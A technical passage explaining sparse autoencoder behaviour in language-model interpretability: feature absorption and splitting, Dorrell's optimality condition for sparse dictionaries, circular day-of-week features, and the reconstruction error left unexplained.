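*Matryoshka SAEs*, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, use nested dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. On "short", that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would stop the latent from firing, which would reduce the L1 norm by 0.59 but add 1 to the error, so it would lower the loss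 only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7.

However, an atom that works well alone may not point along a single feature. If the parent feature is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, as in the artificial data, the single atom with the lowest squared error tilts about 13 degrees from the parent direction $p$ towards the child direction $c$. The larger dictionary then has to use this tilted atom.

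Training a transcoder at several sizes greatly improved its results in Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained at several sizes, recovered slightly fewer features than TopK SAEs on Tang and colleagues' artificial data.

*Archetypal SAEs*, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, restrict the decoder instead. Each atom must be a weighted average of data points, which is meant to make the dictionary more stable. This rules out atoms far from anything in the data, but it doesn't prevent absorption. In the "short" example, the merged atom has the same direction as a real activation vector, so the constraint allows it. The true child direction $c$ never occurs alone and is not an average of vectors that do occur, so a strict version of the constraint would exclude the correct atom.

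### Splitting as dictionaries grow

In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several more specific ones. In a layer 0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This splitting is fairly harmless because the two latents together still cover the letter.

Large dictionaries can also combine features that are independent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, all with perpendicular directions. Six atoms are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each object then uses two of them, for an L1 penalty of 2. With nine atoms, one for each combination, a blue square uses a single atom, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Ten colours and ten shapes would take 20 atoms to represent separately and 100 to represent as combinations. A dictionary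 too small to hold all the combinations has to use the network's features. A large one can lower its loss by replacing those features with combinations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAE latents form a complete set of indivisible units. It tests completeness by *stitching*, which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one without retraining. An added latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it duplicates existing latents, the reconstruction should get worse because the SAE adds the same information twice.

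One study compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE if the latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. The larger SAE had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one, including one that fires on "make sure". When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller SAE was missing information, although this doesn't show that each new latent is a separate feature of the network.

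Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

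This shows that many latents have interpretable parts, but it is weaker evidence that the network has no "Einstein" feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Related features can also overlap in the network itself, as related words did in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, so a real "Einstein" direction could overlap with "scientist" and still be a separate feature.

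### A condition that every optimal dictionary meets

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives which sets of latents can occur at an optimum of the sparsity objective. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, unit-length atoms, nonnegative weights and an ideal encoder, but nothing about how the network produced the data.

Suppose we lower latent $d$ by a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of latent $j$'s value, and add $\varepsilon w_d$ to latent $j$'s atom to compensate. This is a small step towards absorption, and the reconstruction doesn't change. If $\bar z_j$ is the average value of latent $j$ over all inputs, the effects on the L1 cost are:

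- Lowering latent $d$ saves $\varepsilon\bar z_j$ on average.
- Latent $j$'s atom gets longer by about $\varepsilon\,(w_d \cdot w_j)$. Rescaling it to length one makes the latent's weights larger and costs $\varepsilon\,(w_d \cdot w_j)\,\bar z_j$.
- If latent $j$ is ever active while latent $d$ is off, latent $d$ would become negative. To prevent this, latent $d$ has to rise on every input by $\varepsilon$ times the largest value that $j$ reaches while $d$ is off. The SAE's offset $b$ cancels the effect on the reconstruction but not the cost.

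The change doesn't pay if the last cost is at least as large as the net saving. Making the opposite change gives a lower limit, so at an optimum

$$\min_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_j^{(i)}}{\bar z_j}\ \le\ 1 - w_d\cdot w_j\ \le\ \max_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_j^{(i)}}{\bar z_j},$$

where $i$ runs over the inputs on which latent $d$ is off. Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents at once:

$$\big(1 - w_d\cdot w_1,\ \dots,\ 1 - w_d\cdot w_m\big)\ \in\ \mathrm{conv}\left\{\Big(\frac{z_1^{(i)}}{\bar z_1},\ \dots,\ \frac{z_m^{(i)}}{\bar z_m}\Big) : z_d^{(i)} = 0\right\}.$$

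Here conv stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points.

Independent sparse features easily meet the pairwise condition. If two features are each active on 10% of inputs with strength 1, the limits are 0 and 10, while $1 - w_d \cdot w_j$ cannot exceed 2. Correlated features can also meet the condition, as long as each covers its full range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories meet it if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of the categories. If at least half of inputs belong to none, the categories meet it regardless of the angles between their atoms.

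Hierarchical concepts generally fail this condition. A "labrador" feature is always zero when "dog" is off, so both limits are zero, and the condition holds only if the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" that fire together in the way the concepts do. Splitting and absorption both solve this by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own latent, while absorption turns the "dog" latent into one for "dogs other than labradors".

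The sparsity objective would remove a general "dog" latent even if the network had a general "dog" feature, so the absence of that latent from an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks the feature.

### Opposed pairs and very wide dictionaries

Dorrell also explains why some SAEs contain pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found such pairs among the dense latents of SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed latents to be negative.

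Two opposed SAE latents can represent a single dense variable, even if they seem to have separate meanings. Suppose a variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. If the SAE's offset is at −1, one latent can represent the whole variable with weights of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. If the offset is at 0, two opposed latents can represent it with an average weight of 0.67. Dorrell proved that a single variable never needs more than two latents. With a small penalty, one is enough if the variable is at its lowest value on more than half of inputs.

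With unlimited atoms, every input can have an atom that points straight at it from the offset, which gives the lowest possible L1 penalty. Feature splitting can then continue until every *ray* of data, meaning a line outwards from the offset, has its own atom. Splitting stops early only if the data lie on a few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, only four atoms were active, one for each arm. The activation vectors of a language model are unlikely to lie on so few rays, so a larger dictionary will probably keep splitting features more finely, whether or not the network uses the finer features.

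### Data unlike the training set

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents violated it. The pairwise test is easy to pass, because a single token on which the child latent fires without the parent can be enough. A dictionary with heavy absorption would also pass easily, because absorption removes the hierarchies that cause failures.

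The same SAE did break the condition on activations from some other layers. The number of failing pairs was 0 at layer 7, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. At later layers, it was 0 at layer 9 and only 3 at layer 10, even though the SAE could no longer reconstruct the activations there.

Changing the text had a similar effect. French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code caused failures, but English Wikipedia did not. One latent fires on French words inside English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, so several latents for ordinary grammar fire only when it does, though on English text they fire almost entirely without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that used to respond to islands and beaches now fires only when the stray-space latent does.

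These hierarchies come from applying the SAE to data it wasn't trained on. They show that a latent's label can stop being accurate on such data, but not that the network organises French or Python in this way. The condition can help detect inaccurate labels, because checking it doesn't require labels.

### Features that need more than one direction

Dictionary learning also assumes that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that break this assumption. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude could be reducible, but a circle is not, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to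 at most two values.

An SAE can cover a circle only with several atoms. With $n$ equally spaced atoms on a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two neighbours has an L1 cost of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180°/n)}.$$

The sparsity cost is 1.41 with four atoms, 1.11 with seven and 1.01 with twenty. Each extra atom lowers the cost, so a large dictionary may use many latents for one circular feature. Someone who inspects these latents one at a time would see separate labels and miss the circle.

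Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

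They also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector, which is good evidence that the position on the circle affects the calculation. But GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

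It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if position on the circle corresponded to time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

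Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to test whether the shifts affected the model's predictions. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the time by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt about which of two days it was, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along its edge. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

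If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents could describe the days well, because the sparsity objective handles mutually exclusive categories best. The order of the days would still appear only in the angles between the latents' atoms, not in their individual labels. A continuous circle would be harder to describe, because no number of latents would be the natural choice. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which take seven values by definition, so their result may not apply to properties such as colour.

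### What the dictionary leaves out

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of latents from 768 to 1,536 reduced the error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced the error by only 6%. They trained every size on the same 300 million tokens, so the largest SAEs may have needed more data.

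*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error of an SAE with $m$ latents is best described by a power law plus a constant,

$$\text{error} \approx A\,m^{-\alpha} + C,$$

with positive $A$, $\alpha$ and $C$. If this trend continues, the error approaches $C$ however large the dictionary becomes.

The L1 penalty causes some of the reconstruction error by shrinking the latents' activations. At the optimum of Dorrell's loss, whose penalty is $2\lambda$ times the L1 norm, the error's component along each active latent's atom is exactly $\lambda$. For the layer 8 SAE, the training settings implied a typical $\lambda$ of 2.32, and the median measured value was 2.38. A stronger penalty also leaves out more of what the network represents, since even with unlimited atoms, inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the offset activate no latents.

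The objective also limits which features an SAE can leave out without distorting the latents that remain. According to Dorrell, a missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies enough while each latent is off. A missing "labrador" feature doesn't vary when the "dog" latent is off, so the optimal "dog" atom has to tilt towards "labrador", even if the network represents them in perpendicular directions.

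*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the rest of the error into features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, other error that a linear function of the activation vector can predict, and *nonlinear error*, which no such function can predict. A larger dictionary should reduce the first part. Nonlinear error is harder for another SAE to learn, which suggests that it contains fewer missing features with a single direction. It also worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Searching for a better code for each input reduced it only slightly, so little of it comes from the simple encoder.
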